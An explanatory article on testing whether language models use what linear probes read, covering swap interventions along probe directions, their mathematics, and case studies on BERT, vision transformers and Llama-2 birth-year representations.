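# Swapping a concept along a probe direction: testing whether a model's output depends on what a probe reads

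## How a concept is swapped along a probe direction

Swapping a concept along a probe direction tests whether a neural network uses information that researchers can read from its internal state. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs that differ in one concept, such as a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one. A linear probe, a simple statistical tool for detecting concepts, gives a number for each run. The experimenter then changes the first run's internal state along the probe's direction so that its number matches the second run's. If the network relies on what the probe reads, its output should change as though the subject itself had changed. If the output doesn't change, the network contains the information but doesn't use it, at least along that direction. This test matters for AI safety because researchers have proposed using probes for truth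 and deception to monitor what language models write.

### Reading a concept from an activation

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, the model computes a vector of several hundred to many thousand numbers, called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes the vectors built up by the layers below and adds its own contribution. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones only through this stream, so it is a convenient place to intervene. At the top of the stack, a final matrix turns the last vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

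To fit a linear probe, a researcher collects activations from labelled inputs and looks for weights $p$ and a constant $b$ such that $p \cdot h + b$ predicts the label from the activation $h$. Dividing $p$ by its length gives a unit vector $v$, the probe direction, and the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives the position of an activation along it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) recounts how researchers have used linear probes to decode factual knowledge, refusal and the language of a text. High accuracy may not mean that the activations encode the concept, because a probe can memorise which words go with which label. Researchers introduced control tasks to check for this, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. In these tasks every word type gets a random label, and if a probe predicts those labels well too, its accuracy on the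 concept is little evidence that the activations encode it.

None of this shows whether the network uses what a probe reads. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes the hidden values $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the second hidden value and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first hidden value recovers $i+j$ without error, yet overwriting that value with any other number would not change the output.

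In a large model, the features a probe reads can partly overlap with those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that tells true from false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The study ranks these features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two rankings hardly agree, with an overlap of about 12% and a rank correlation of 0.10. Removing features that both the probe and the model rely on flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features flipped 6% when only the probe relied on them and 1% when they were random. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's own reading. A probe's weights alone therefore do not show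 which part of the activation the model uses. Finding out requires changing the activation and observing the prediction. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calls this causal probing, in contrast to classical probing, which looks for correlations.

### The swap, step by step

Write $h_{\text{base}}$ for the activation at some layer and position when the network runs on the base input, and $h_{\text{source}}$ for the activation at the same place when it runs on the source input. The swap replaces $h_{\text{base}}$ with

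$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v .$$

Any activation $h$ is the sum of a component along $v$, which is $(v \cdot h)v$, and a remainder perpendicular to $v$. The formula replaces the base's component along $v$ with the source's and keeps the base's remainder, so readings along every direction perpendicular to $v$ stay the same. Because $v \cdot v = 1$, the probe then gives the same reading as it did on the source input. The probe's constant $b$ cancels, so it does not affect the swap.

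Replacing part of the base run's activation with its value from the source run is called an interchange intervention. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a version for concepts that are spread over many entries of the activation. The experimenter rotates the activation to coordinates in which the concept has its own axes, replaces the values on those axes with those from the source run, and rotates back. A linear probe supplies such coordinates, with the concept in the span of its weights and everything else in the directions perpendicular to that span. A probe for several classes has several weight vectors, so the experimenter swaps the values in a subspace instead of along a single line.

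The experimenter first chooses pairs of inputs, which should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for instance, pairs the question of whether A causes B with the question of whether B causes A. The model must also respond differently to the two inputs, or there is no change for the swap to reproduce. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) keep only tasks where replacing the whole input with the other one in the pair, the source, reliably moves a model's output towards the source's answer.

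Next, the researcher writes down what the network should output if only the concept took its value from the source. Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network hypothesized to add three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's intermediate sum with the source's should yield 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This prediction is demanding because the inputs' own answers are 6 and 15.

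The next step is to swap the value and compare the output with the prediction. In the small network with hidden values $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, the base run produces (3, 6, 3). If the source run's $i+j$ is 9, swapping the intermediate sum should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping the first hidden value gives (9, 6, 3), but the output remains 6, so the network does not use that value as the intermediate sum. Swapping the second gives an output of 15 instead of 12, so the second value is not the intermediate sum either. Often the concept alone decides between the base answer and the source answer, and then the predicted output is the source answer.

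### What decides the size of the effect

Let the output be a single number, such as the score of one answer minus the score of another, and regard it as a function of the activation at the chosen place, with everything later recomputed. Let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, that is, the rate at which the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. The swap moves the activation by $(v \cdot \Delta)v$. To first order, a movement changes the output by its dot product with $w$, so the effect of the swap is

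$$w \cdot \big[(v \cdot \Delta)\,v\big] = (v \cdot w)(v \cdot \Delta).$$

The factor $v \cdot \Delta$ is the distance between the two inputs along the direction, which must be large compared with the noise for a probe to work. The factor $v \cdot w$ is how strongly later computation responds to movement along the direction, and fitting a probe does not take it into account. If either factor is close to zero, the swap barely changes the output, and the direction is inert. An inert direction is disconnected if inputs differ along it but later layers do not read it, and dormant if later layers would respond to movement along it but natural inputs hardly differ along it.

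A two-dimensional example shows how a probe can succeed while its swap fails. Let the base activation be (1, 2), the source activation (5, 0), and the output $2h_1 - h_2$, so the outputs are 0 and 10. Suppose the probe direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The probe's reading is 2.2 on the base and 3.0 on the source, and if other inputs cluster near these two values, a threshold at 2.6 separates them perfectly. The swap has to raise the base reading by 0.8, so the new activation is (1, 2) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 2.64), and the output is 2.96 − 2.64 = 0.32. The formula gives the same result, since $w = (2, -1)$, $v \cdot w = 0.4$, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The swap changes the concept completely by the probe's reading, but moves the output only about 3% of the way from 0 to 10.

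The other 9.68 comes from the perpendicular direction $u = (0.8, -0.6)$, for which $u \cdot w = 2.2$ and $u \cdot \Delta = 4.4$. This direction also separates the two inputs, with readings of −0.4 and 4.0, though the fitting could still favour $v$ if readings along $u$ scattered more from input to input. The failed swap therefore does not show that the network makes no use of the concept, because the network may well use it along a direction other than the probe's. Distributed alignment search (DAS) addresses this problem by learning the direction through gradient descent on the outputs of the swaps.

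It is no accident that 0.32 and 9.68 add up to 10. For any full set of perpendicular unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_D$,

$$\sum_i (v_i \cdot w)(v_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta ,$$

and the right-hand side is the first-order effect of copying the entire activation from the source run. That operation is whole-state patching. It involves no learning and no selection, so it shows what the network itself transmits through the chosen place. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove the sum rule for single directions and for subspaces, and they checked their first-order statements in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

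The terms of the sum can be negative, which has an awkward consequence: a part can exceed the whole. In an example of theirs, the inputs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. The unit vector halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the vector perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The extra comes from a push of 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ at all but to which the output happens to respond. Such a push can leave the network in an off-distribution state, one that it does not produce on natural inputs. An effect larger than that of whole-state patching is thus no sign that a direction captures the concept especially well. (With the output $2h_1 - h_2$ the problem cannot arise, because there $\Delta$ and $w$ point the same way.)

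All this is exact when the output is a linear function of the activation, but only approximate in a real network. Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient at the midpoint between the base and source activations, which leaves a third-order error for whole-state patching but a second-order error for swaps of a part. Interactions between directions prevent the effects of separate swaps from adding up to the effect of patching the whole state. For example, suppose the output is $h_1 h_2$, a crude logical "and", with base (0, 0) and source (1, 1). Whole-state patching moves the output from 0 to 1, but swapping either coordinate alone leaves it at 0, even though both coordinates matter.

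### Scoring the swaps

In experiments on language models, the output is usually a logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that fits the source minus the logit of the answer that fits the base. This difference equals the log odds of the first answer against the second. The total effect $T$ is the change in this difference when the source input replaces the whole base input. A swap's share of the total effect is its own effect divided by $T$. In the two-number example, this share is 3.2% for the probe direction and 96.8% for the perpendicular direction.

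Whole-state patching delivers all of $T$ when every path from the input to the output runs through the patched place. This happens at the last position after the last layer, or when the experimenter patches all positions of one layer together (for two inputs whose tokens line up). Patching a single position in a middle layer can deliver less, because the rest of the sentence still carries the base's information forward. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested two versions of a film review that differ in two words, and at layer 2, patching either word alone moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. A direction with a 40% share of $T$ may therefore carry nearly everything that passes through its position, so the share is hard to interpret without the effect of whole-state patching for comparison.

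These quantities belong to causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework that splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the base input is kept and only the mediator takes its value from the source. Whole-state patching measures this effect with the whole activation as the mediator, and the swap measures it with the single number $v \cdot h$ as the mediator. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues instead run the source input, put the base's value back into the mediator, and define the indirect effect as the amount of the output change that disappears. The two definitions agree for a linear output. For the logical "and", the first gives zero because swapping one coordinate into the base run does not change the output, while the second gives the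 full output change because restoring one coordinate in the source run reverses it.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the hypothesised concept predicts. If the two-number network answered "yes" whenever its output exceeded 5, a swap along the probe direction would count as a failure and a swap along the perpendicular direction as a success. IIA can score predictions like the 12 in the addition example, which a comparison of the two inputs' own answers would miss. But because it applies a threshold, it gives the same score to a swap just large enough to change the answer and one that overshoots threefold. It also overstates support for the hypothesis on pairs where the predicted output is the one the base already has, because a swap that does nothing counts as a success. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues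 base their success rates on swaps with a change in the output label.

### Deletion, addition and random directions

Researchers often delete a direction or add a scaled copy of its vector to the activation (steering) instead of swapping along it. The three operations are easy to confuse because they all move the activation along the same line, but they move it different distances. In the table, $h$ is the base activation, and the last column continues the two-number example.

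| Operation | New activation | First-order effect | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | $h + (v \cdot \Delta)v$ | $(v \cdot w)(v \cdot \Delta)$ | +0.32 |
| Deletion | $h - (v \cdot h)v$ | $-(v \cdot w)(v \cdot h)$ | −0.88 |
| Addition of $\alpha v$ | $h + \alpha v$ | $\alpha (v \cdot w)$ | +10 at $\alpha$ = 25 |

Deletion moves the output almost three times as far as the swap, and away from the source's answer, because it sets the probe's reading to zero. Neither input produces that reading, and the step from 2.2 down to 0 is longer than the step from 2.2 up to 3.0. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* recounts a study in which Elazar and colleagues measured the drop in performance after deletion. Such a drop is evidence that the model relies on something along the direction, but it does not show that the model treats the reading as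 a value of the concept. Geiger and colleagues make the same distinction for ablations in general, which give evidence about whether a model uses a concept but not about how. *Causal Tongue-Tie* addresses both questions by applying a deletion and a swap to the same readout direction.

Addition has the opposite fault, because at a strength of 25 it produces the source's answer exactly, along a direction that carries only 3% of the effect. The activation is then (16, 22), far from both (1, 2) and (5, 0). If the experimenter can choose any strength, almost any direction with a nonzero $v \cdot w$ can produce the source's answer. The swap fixes the strength, because the start and end points along $v$ are both readings from actual inputs.

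Even so, an output might change merely because any push of that size would change it. A plain swap along a random direction is too weak a control, because it usually moves the activation only a short distance. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, that distance is typically about 1/64 of the length of $\Delta$, and by the sum rule the average random swap has 1/4,096 of the first-order effect of whole-state patching. A fair control pushes the activation along the random direction by the same distance as the real swap, $v \cdot \Delta$. Any difference in the results must then come from how strongly later layers respond to the two directions.

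*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with most of these controls. It uses 1,200 pairs of unfinished sentences, and each sentence depends on a concept that it does not name. For example, to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model should first arrive at "black hole". In each pair, one sentence needs concept C and its partner needs concept D. Replacing C with D in the first sentence is predicted to produce the partner's answer. The edit uses a separate direction for each concept, so it is not quite a swap along one direction, and the directions come from the model's processing of the concept's name rather than from a probe. The full version deletes the component along C at the last 12 positions of the prompt and adds the direction of D at the final n positions, where n is the number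 of tokens in D, in a fixed set of layers. The strength of the addition is the reading along D in the unedited partner sentence, so the team could not tune it to the outcome. The other conditions only add D, only delete C, or add a random direction at the matched strength.

A trial counts as a clean replacement when the partner's answer enters the model's ten most likely continuations and the original answer drops out of them. The table gives the percentage of each model's 2,400 trials that were clean replacements, for the variant that uses J-lens, one of the study's two readout methods.

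| Model | Delete and add | Add only | Delete only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The random pushes left the original answer in the top ten in about 90% or more of trials, so a push of that size is not enough by itself. Deletion alone drove the original answer out of the top ten in more than half of the trials in every model, which could reasonably be taken as evidence that the models rely on the direction. But the partner's answer appeared in only 4 to 5% of those trials, at most a few percentage points more often than after a random push. Adding alone brought in the partner's answer much more often (20 to 58%), but in all except the largest model, the original answer frequently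 remained alongside it.

The random arm only adds, so the design has no control that deletes an equally large component along an unrelated direction, at the same 12 positions and in the same layers. Without that control, some of the answers lost in the delete-only arm may be due to the disturbance alone.

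## Entailment and grammatical number in BERT

Around 2020, researchers began to compare probes and swaps in the same network. They mostly used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting missing words, and researchers can then train it further to classify sentences. Its base version has 12 layers and 768-entry activations.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, trained BERT to judge whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). The two sentences differ in a single noun. "The children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. A short algorithm solves the task by finding the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the sentences contain "not".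 The team probed for the noun relation at three token positions in each of BERT's 12 layers and recovered it with high accuracy at 34 of these 36 locations.

The team then used trial swaps to choose the most promising place and copied the whole activation there from every example into every other, about seven million swaps in all. The largest group they found in which every swap gave the label the algorithm predicts had 98 examples, under 4% of the 2,678 in the dataset. A group of that size is still far larger than chance would produce. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below one hundred-millionth. The search was greedy and covered only one place exhaustively, so larger groups may exist.

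### Noun phrases and negation

A year later, Geiger and colleagues used a harder entailment task, whose sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread", can also include adjectives, adverbs and negations. The network must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). BERT labels 88.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word.

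The hypothesised causal model is a tree. It compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and continues upwards until it reaches the relation between the whole sentences. Each intermediate relation is a variable that BERT might compute. The researchers tested these variables one at a time.

In a simplified version of the paper's example, the base premise is about "some happy baker" and the hypothesis is about "no baker", with the rest of the two sentences identical. The label is contradiction, because every happy baker is a baker. In the source, the premise is about "every happy person" and the hypothesis is about "some happy baker". Its label is entailment, but its noun phrases go from the general to the specific. If the swap moves only this relation into the base, the model should treat the base as if its premise were about "some baker"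 and its hypothesis about "no happy baker". Both of those can be true, so the model should output neutral, which is neither the base's label nor the source's.

For each variable, the team tried dozens of places in the network. At each place, they ran a million swaps, one for every ordered pair from 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. They then looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap, in either direction, gave the predicted label. The table shows the size of this subset at the best place, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples, for five of the 13 variables in their results.

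| Relation between the two sentences' | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Negations | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Object adjectives | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Verbs | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Subject nouns | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The best location for the object noun phrases was layer 4, at the position of the premise's object adjective. These percentages have the same weakness as IIA on pairs where no change is predicted, because a subset needs only one pair with a predicted change to count. The team also tested 22 variants of the causal model that added a word to the noun-phrase comparison or left out one or two. All did worse, but adding the premise's subject noun reduced the subset only from 38.3% to 37.2%. The evidence that BERT computes something like the object noun-phrase relation is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly which words that relation includes.

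Geiger and colleagues also mapped probe accuracy and swap success by layer and token. For the object noun phrases, probes detected the relation at nearly all the places tested, but swaps succeeded at only a few. Some of this gap is inevitable because BERT's classifier takes its input only from a marker token at the start of the text. As they note in the appendix, changing any other token's representation in the last layer can't affect the output, even if a probe detects the relation there.

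Probing and swapping agreed better in other respects, and the appendix describes similar trends in both for nouns, adjectives, verbs and whole phrases. They diverged unexpectedly for negation. The team corrected probe accuracy with a control task, but there are so few combinations of negation words that the control probe could memorise their random labels, which brought the corrected score down to almost zero. In the swaps, negation had the second-largest consistent subset. A researcher who used the corrected score to decide where to intervene would have missed it.

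All these swaps copied a token's entire activation, so they cannot show which part of it carries the relation.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) restricted the edit to directions that probes had found. They studied sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where BERT has to fill the blank with "is" or "are". The blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the correct verb is "is", which agrees with "skater". If BERT treated the blank as part of the clause, it should prefer "are", which agrees with "officers".

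To find out how BERT encodes the clause boundary, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then removed the classifier's direction from all the activations and trained a second classifier on what was left. They repeated this until they had eight perpendicular directions. This method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds information that a single probe would miss. Later directions usually predict the concept less well, so adding more of them makes the set more complete but less specific.

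The training sentences were designed to keep out other information. The same word appeared inside a relative clause in one sentence and outside one in another, and all verbs were in the past tense, so their forms did not show whether a subject was singular or plural.

The edit then pushes the activation at the blank to one side of all eight boundaries. Let $w_1, \dots, w_8$ be the directions as unit vectors, and let $h_N$ be the part of the activation $h$ that is perpendicular to all of them. The activation that places the blank inside the clause is

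$$h_{\text{inside}} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i ,$$

and a minus sign before the sum places it outside. With $\alpha = 1$, a reading on the wrong side of a boundary moves to its mirror image, and a reading on the right side stays where it is. The main experiments used $\alpha = 4$. If the blank's reading along one direction is −0.5, for example, the edit changes it to +2.0 for "inside" and to −2.0 for "outside".

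A swap takes its new reading from another sentence, whereas this edit calculates it from the base sentence alone. If the base reading is close to zero, the edit hardly moves it, even if real words inside clauses have readings far from zero. If the base reading is large, the edit can move it beyond the reading of any real word. The edit also makes all eight readings point the same way, which may be rare in real text because the later classifiers make more mistakes. It therefore tests whether BERT responds to the direction, but is weaker evidence of how BERT responds to values that real sentences produce.

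The researchers measured the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Before the edit, this share averaged about 8% in sentences where the two nouns differ in number. Moving the blank into the clause raised it in layers 5 to 8, by up to 14 percentage points in layer 7. Moving the blank further outside lowered it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but it had little room to fall. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered it by up to 16 points.

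Probes detected the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy in every layer above the initial word embeddings, but editing it affected agreement only in the middle layers. The edit had no significant effect where the boundary should not matter, such as in sentences without a relative clause or with two nouns of the same number. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the types partly in the same way.

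The failures in the early and late layers are less conclusive. After an early edit, later layers might recompute the boundary from the other words, and by the last layers BERT may already have selected the verb. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about negative results because the directions come from linear classifiers, while the layers that process them are nonlinear. They also found that very large edits, especially with $\alpha = 8$, caused some errors in the control sentences, and suggest that these edits may move the activation too far from its natural distribution.

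### Deleting the answer itself

An experiment on entailment shows that a negative result can be misleading. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used sentences whose label depends on only two features, the relation between two nouns and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses that relation. They used INLP to delete each feature from the final activation of the marker token, the classifier's only input. Deleting either feature, or both together, barely changed accuracy in the two models that had learned the task best.

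They then deleted the entailment label itself. Any classifier that performs well must use information about the label at this point, because it receives nothing else. The table gives percentages before and after the deletion for five models, three of them based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The names after the dashes are training datasets or procedures.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Task accuracy |
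|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large – MNLI, HELP | 78.1 → 40.6 | 79.8 → 78.2 |
| RoBERTa-large – double fine-tuning | 82.8 → 57.9 | 80.2 → 63.7 |
| RoBERTa-large – MNLI | 73.6 → 58.3 | 57.4 → 57.5 |
| BERT – SNLI, HELP | 47.1 → 47.4 | 45.9 → 45.9 |
| BERT – SNLI | 42.4 → 42.2 | 49.4 → 49.4 |

We can learn little from the BERT rows, because the deletion did not reduce probe accuracy and so may have removed almost nothing. The first row is more striking. After the deletion, a new linear probe found the label in only 41% of cases, yet the network's classifier still got 78% right, so the information must have survived in a form that the classifier could use and the new probe missed. Only the second model's performance fell by a large amount.

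Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activations contain many copies of the information and that deleting a few directions leaves enough of them intact. They therefore tried the opposite edit, keeping only the directions that the probes had found and deleting everything else. As they added these directions back one by one, accuracy rose quickly for the label, the two features combined and the noun relation, faster and more steadily than with random directions. For the feature that describes the surrounding sentence, the advantage over random directions was too small to show that the classifier depends on it.

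### Parts that act but are hard to read

Researchers have since found other networks in which probes can read information that the output does not seem to depend on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines two-layer networks trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, but deleting the directions they used had almost no effect. Performance collapsed when attention to the most recent open bracket was blocked, and recovered when that attention was restored, which is evidence that the networks rely on it instead. In larger models, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes worked uniformly well across the layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, but interventions had only a localised effect. Probes that predict a number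 can also find directions that don't affect the output, as with birth years in Llama-2-7B.

The opposite can also happen. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. It has one token for each image patch and a separate summary token that provides the final count. The network counted the shapes correctly in every training and test image. They copied whole token activations between images with different numbers of shapes, and trained linear probes to read the total count from individual tokens.

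In one experiment, the source image contained a square and a rectangle, while the base image contained only the same square in the same place. Copying the square's activation from the source to the base in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Since the square was the same in both images, its token must have contained information about the rest of the image. Probes could read the total count only weakly from such tokens in these layers. In the final layers the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but swapping the tokens no longer affected the answer.

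The summary token showed a different mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the count changed the answer only when the swap was made in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention is still adding information to the summary token in the middle layers and can overwrite an early edit.

Their experiment shows that a token can influence the answer even when a probe can barely read the concept from it. But the probe had to identify the exact count from ten possibilities, while the swap only had to move the answer from 1 to 2 or back. A token that carried a rough signal for "more than one shape" could therefore change the answer without letting the probe recover the exact count. Consistent with this, when the source image had four shapes and the base had one, copying the rectangle and any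 two squares never raised the count to four. Huang and Chang checked 20 image pairs, all in one network, and they swapped whole tokens, so the direction that carries the signal remains unknown.

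## Birth years in Llama-2-7B

A failed swap is easier to interpret when researchers already know that some direction in the network would have worked. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found such directions for birth years in Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models from Meta. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in the workshop paper *Pretty Linear Liars*, could then test whether an ordinary linear probe finds one too. In their experiments, it did so only when the fitting procedure penalised large weights. Without a penalty, the probe fitted the birth years best, but swaps along its direction had almost no effect.

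### Directions that change the year

Heinzerling and Inui asked the models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" about 1,000 well-known people and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then used partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions whose readings covary strongly with a target, in this case the year the model gave, correct or not. In Llama-2-7B, readings along 11 directions explained 90% of the variation in the answers, and three directions explained at least four-fifths of that.

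Heinzerling and Inui tested the directions by adding multiples of each direction's vector to the activation, in steps that covered the range of readings on real inputs. The larger Llama-2-13B correctly gives Popper's birth year as 1902. Steps along the fifth direction moved its answer up through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012, and steps the other way moved it down to 1880. The first direction covaries most strongly with the answers but controlled them less well. It raised the year only to 1941, and steps the other way gave answers that jumped around between 1619 and 1888. Across 100 people not used to find the directions, the average rank correlation between the size of the edit and the resulting year was 0.84 in the 13B model.

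These edits covered five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once, partly because later layers can undo a change made in only one place. They also affected answers about other quantities. In Llama-2-7B, the average rank correlation was 0.65 for the property an edit targeted and 0.53 for the others. Some spillover is reasonable, since someone born later will usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this smaller model may also share directions for "larger" and "smaller" across many kinds of number, so a birth-year direction in it may represent other quantities too.

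### A swap between decades

Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts of the form "Karl Popper was born in 19", all about people born between 1900 and 1999, so that the next digit gives the decade. Their probes read the 4,096-entry activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, where swaps had worked best in an earlier comparison of layers. Unlike Heinzerling and Inui, they fitted the probes to people's true birth years.

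They summarised the model's output as an expected decade,

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(d),$$

where $P(d)$ is the probability of the digit $d$ after rescaling the ten digits' probabilities to add up to 1. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 and "3" a probability of 0.3, the expected decade is 2.3. Suppose the base is a person born in the 1920s and the source a person born in the 1980s. A swap along a direction that the model uses for birth year should move the expected decade from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source's true decade. An output that stays at 2 in this example contributes 36 to the average, and one that moves to 5 contributes 9.

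The team compared three ways of choosing the direction. An unregularised probe uses ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. A ridge probe minimises the same sum plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights. The team fitted ridge probes for about a dozen values of $\lambda$ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. DAS, which learns its direction from the outcomes of the swaps, served as the reference.

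| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance of readings | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe, $\lambda$ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The birth years are scaled to a variance of 1, so a probe loss of 0.067 means that the unregularised probe explains 93% of the variance. The ridge probe explains 75%, and the best linear fit along the DAS direction explains 31%. The order is reversed for swaps. Swapping along the unregularised probe's direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as with no swap, while the ridge and DAS directions roughly halve it.

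In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within two or three degrees of perpendicular. The unregularised probe, at 84.7° from the DAS direction, therefore leans slightly towards it, while the ridge probe, at 26.3°, is far closer than chance would produce. The team fitted the ridge probe to birth years alone and used swaps only to choose $\lambda$, while DAS was not trained to predict birth years from activations. The similarity between the directions found by these two methods is better evidence than DAS's low intervention loss, which DAS optimised directly.

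### Why the best predictor points the wrong way

The explanation starts from the principal components of the activations. These are perpendicular directions along which the readings are uncorrelated with one another across the dataset. Some are loud (their readings vary a lot between prompts) and some are quiet. Because the readings are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. Let $z_j$ be the reading of prompt $j$ along one component and $f_j$ the birth year, both with their averages subtracted. The weight $w$ on that component minimises

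$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the component's readings and the birth year, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the readings, and $n$ is the number of prompts. Without a penalty, the weight is simply covariance divided by variance.

In any finite sample, a component unrelated to birth years has a small covariance with them. Its typical size is $\sigma_v \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the component and $\sigma_f$ is that of the birth years. Dividing by $\sigma_v^2$ gives a typical weight of $\sigma_f / (\sigma_v \sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ approaches zero. With a penalty, the divisor cannot fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight is at most about $\sigma_v \sigma_f \sqrt{n}/\lambda$, which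 shrinks to zero with $\sigma_v$.

To see how this affects the probe's direction, suppose the model uses only one component for birth year, with variance 4 and covariance 0.6. A second, irrelevant component has variance 0.0001. With 8,000 prompts, its typical chance covariance is 0.01/√8000, or about 0.00011.

| | Loud component | Quiet component |
|---|---|---|
| Weight without a penalty | 0.15 | 1.12 |
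| Weight with $\lambda$ = 10,000 | 0.114 | 0.00009 |
| Covariance with birth year | 0.6 | 0.00011 |

The unregularised probe still gets nearly all its information from the loud component. A typical reading along that component contributes 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 to the prediction, while the quiet one contributes 1.12 × 0.01, or about 0.01. But a swap follows the weight vector, which points 82° away from the loud component. If the base and the source differ by 4 along the loud component and not at all along the quiet one, the swap moves the loud component by only 0.07 and the quiet one by 0.53, which is 53 of its standard deviations. Emneby and colleagues argue that copying a reading from a real source limits the risk of off-distribution states, but a realistic reading does not guarantee that the individual components are realistic. The ridge penalty adds $\lambda/n$ = 1.25 to both variances. This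 hardly affects the loud component's weight and divides the quiet one's by 12,500, so a swap along the ridge direction transfers almost exactly what the model uses.

When $\lambda$ is very large, differences in variance have little effect on the weights, which become nearly proportional to the covariances in the last row. The ridge direction therefore approaches the direction of covariance with the target, which need not be the direction of greatest variance. A component with zero covariance with the target gets zero weight, even if its variance is high.

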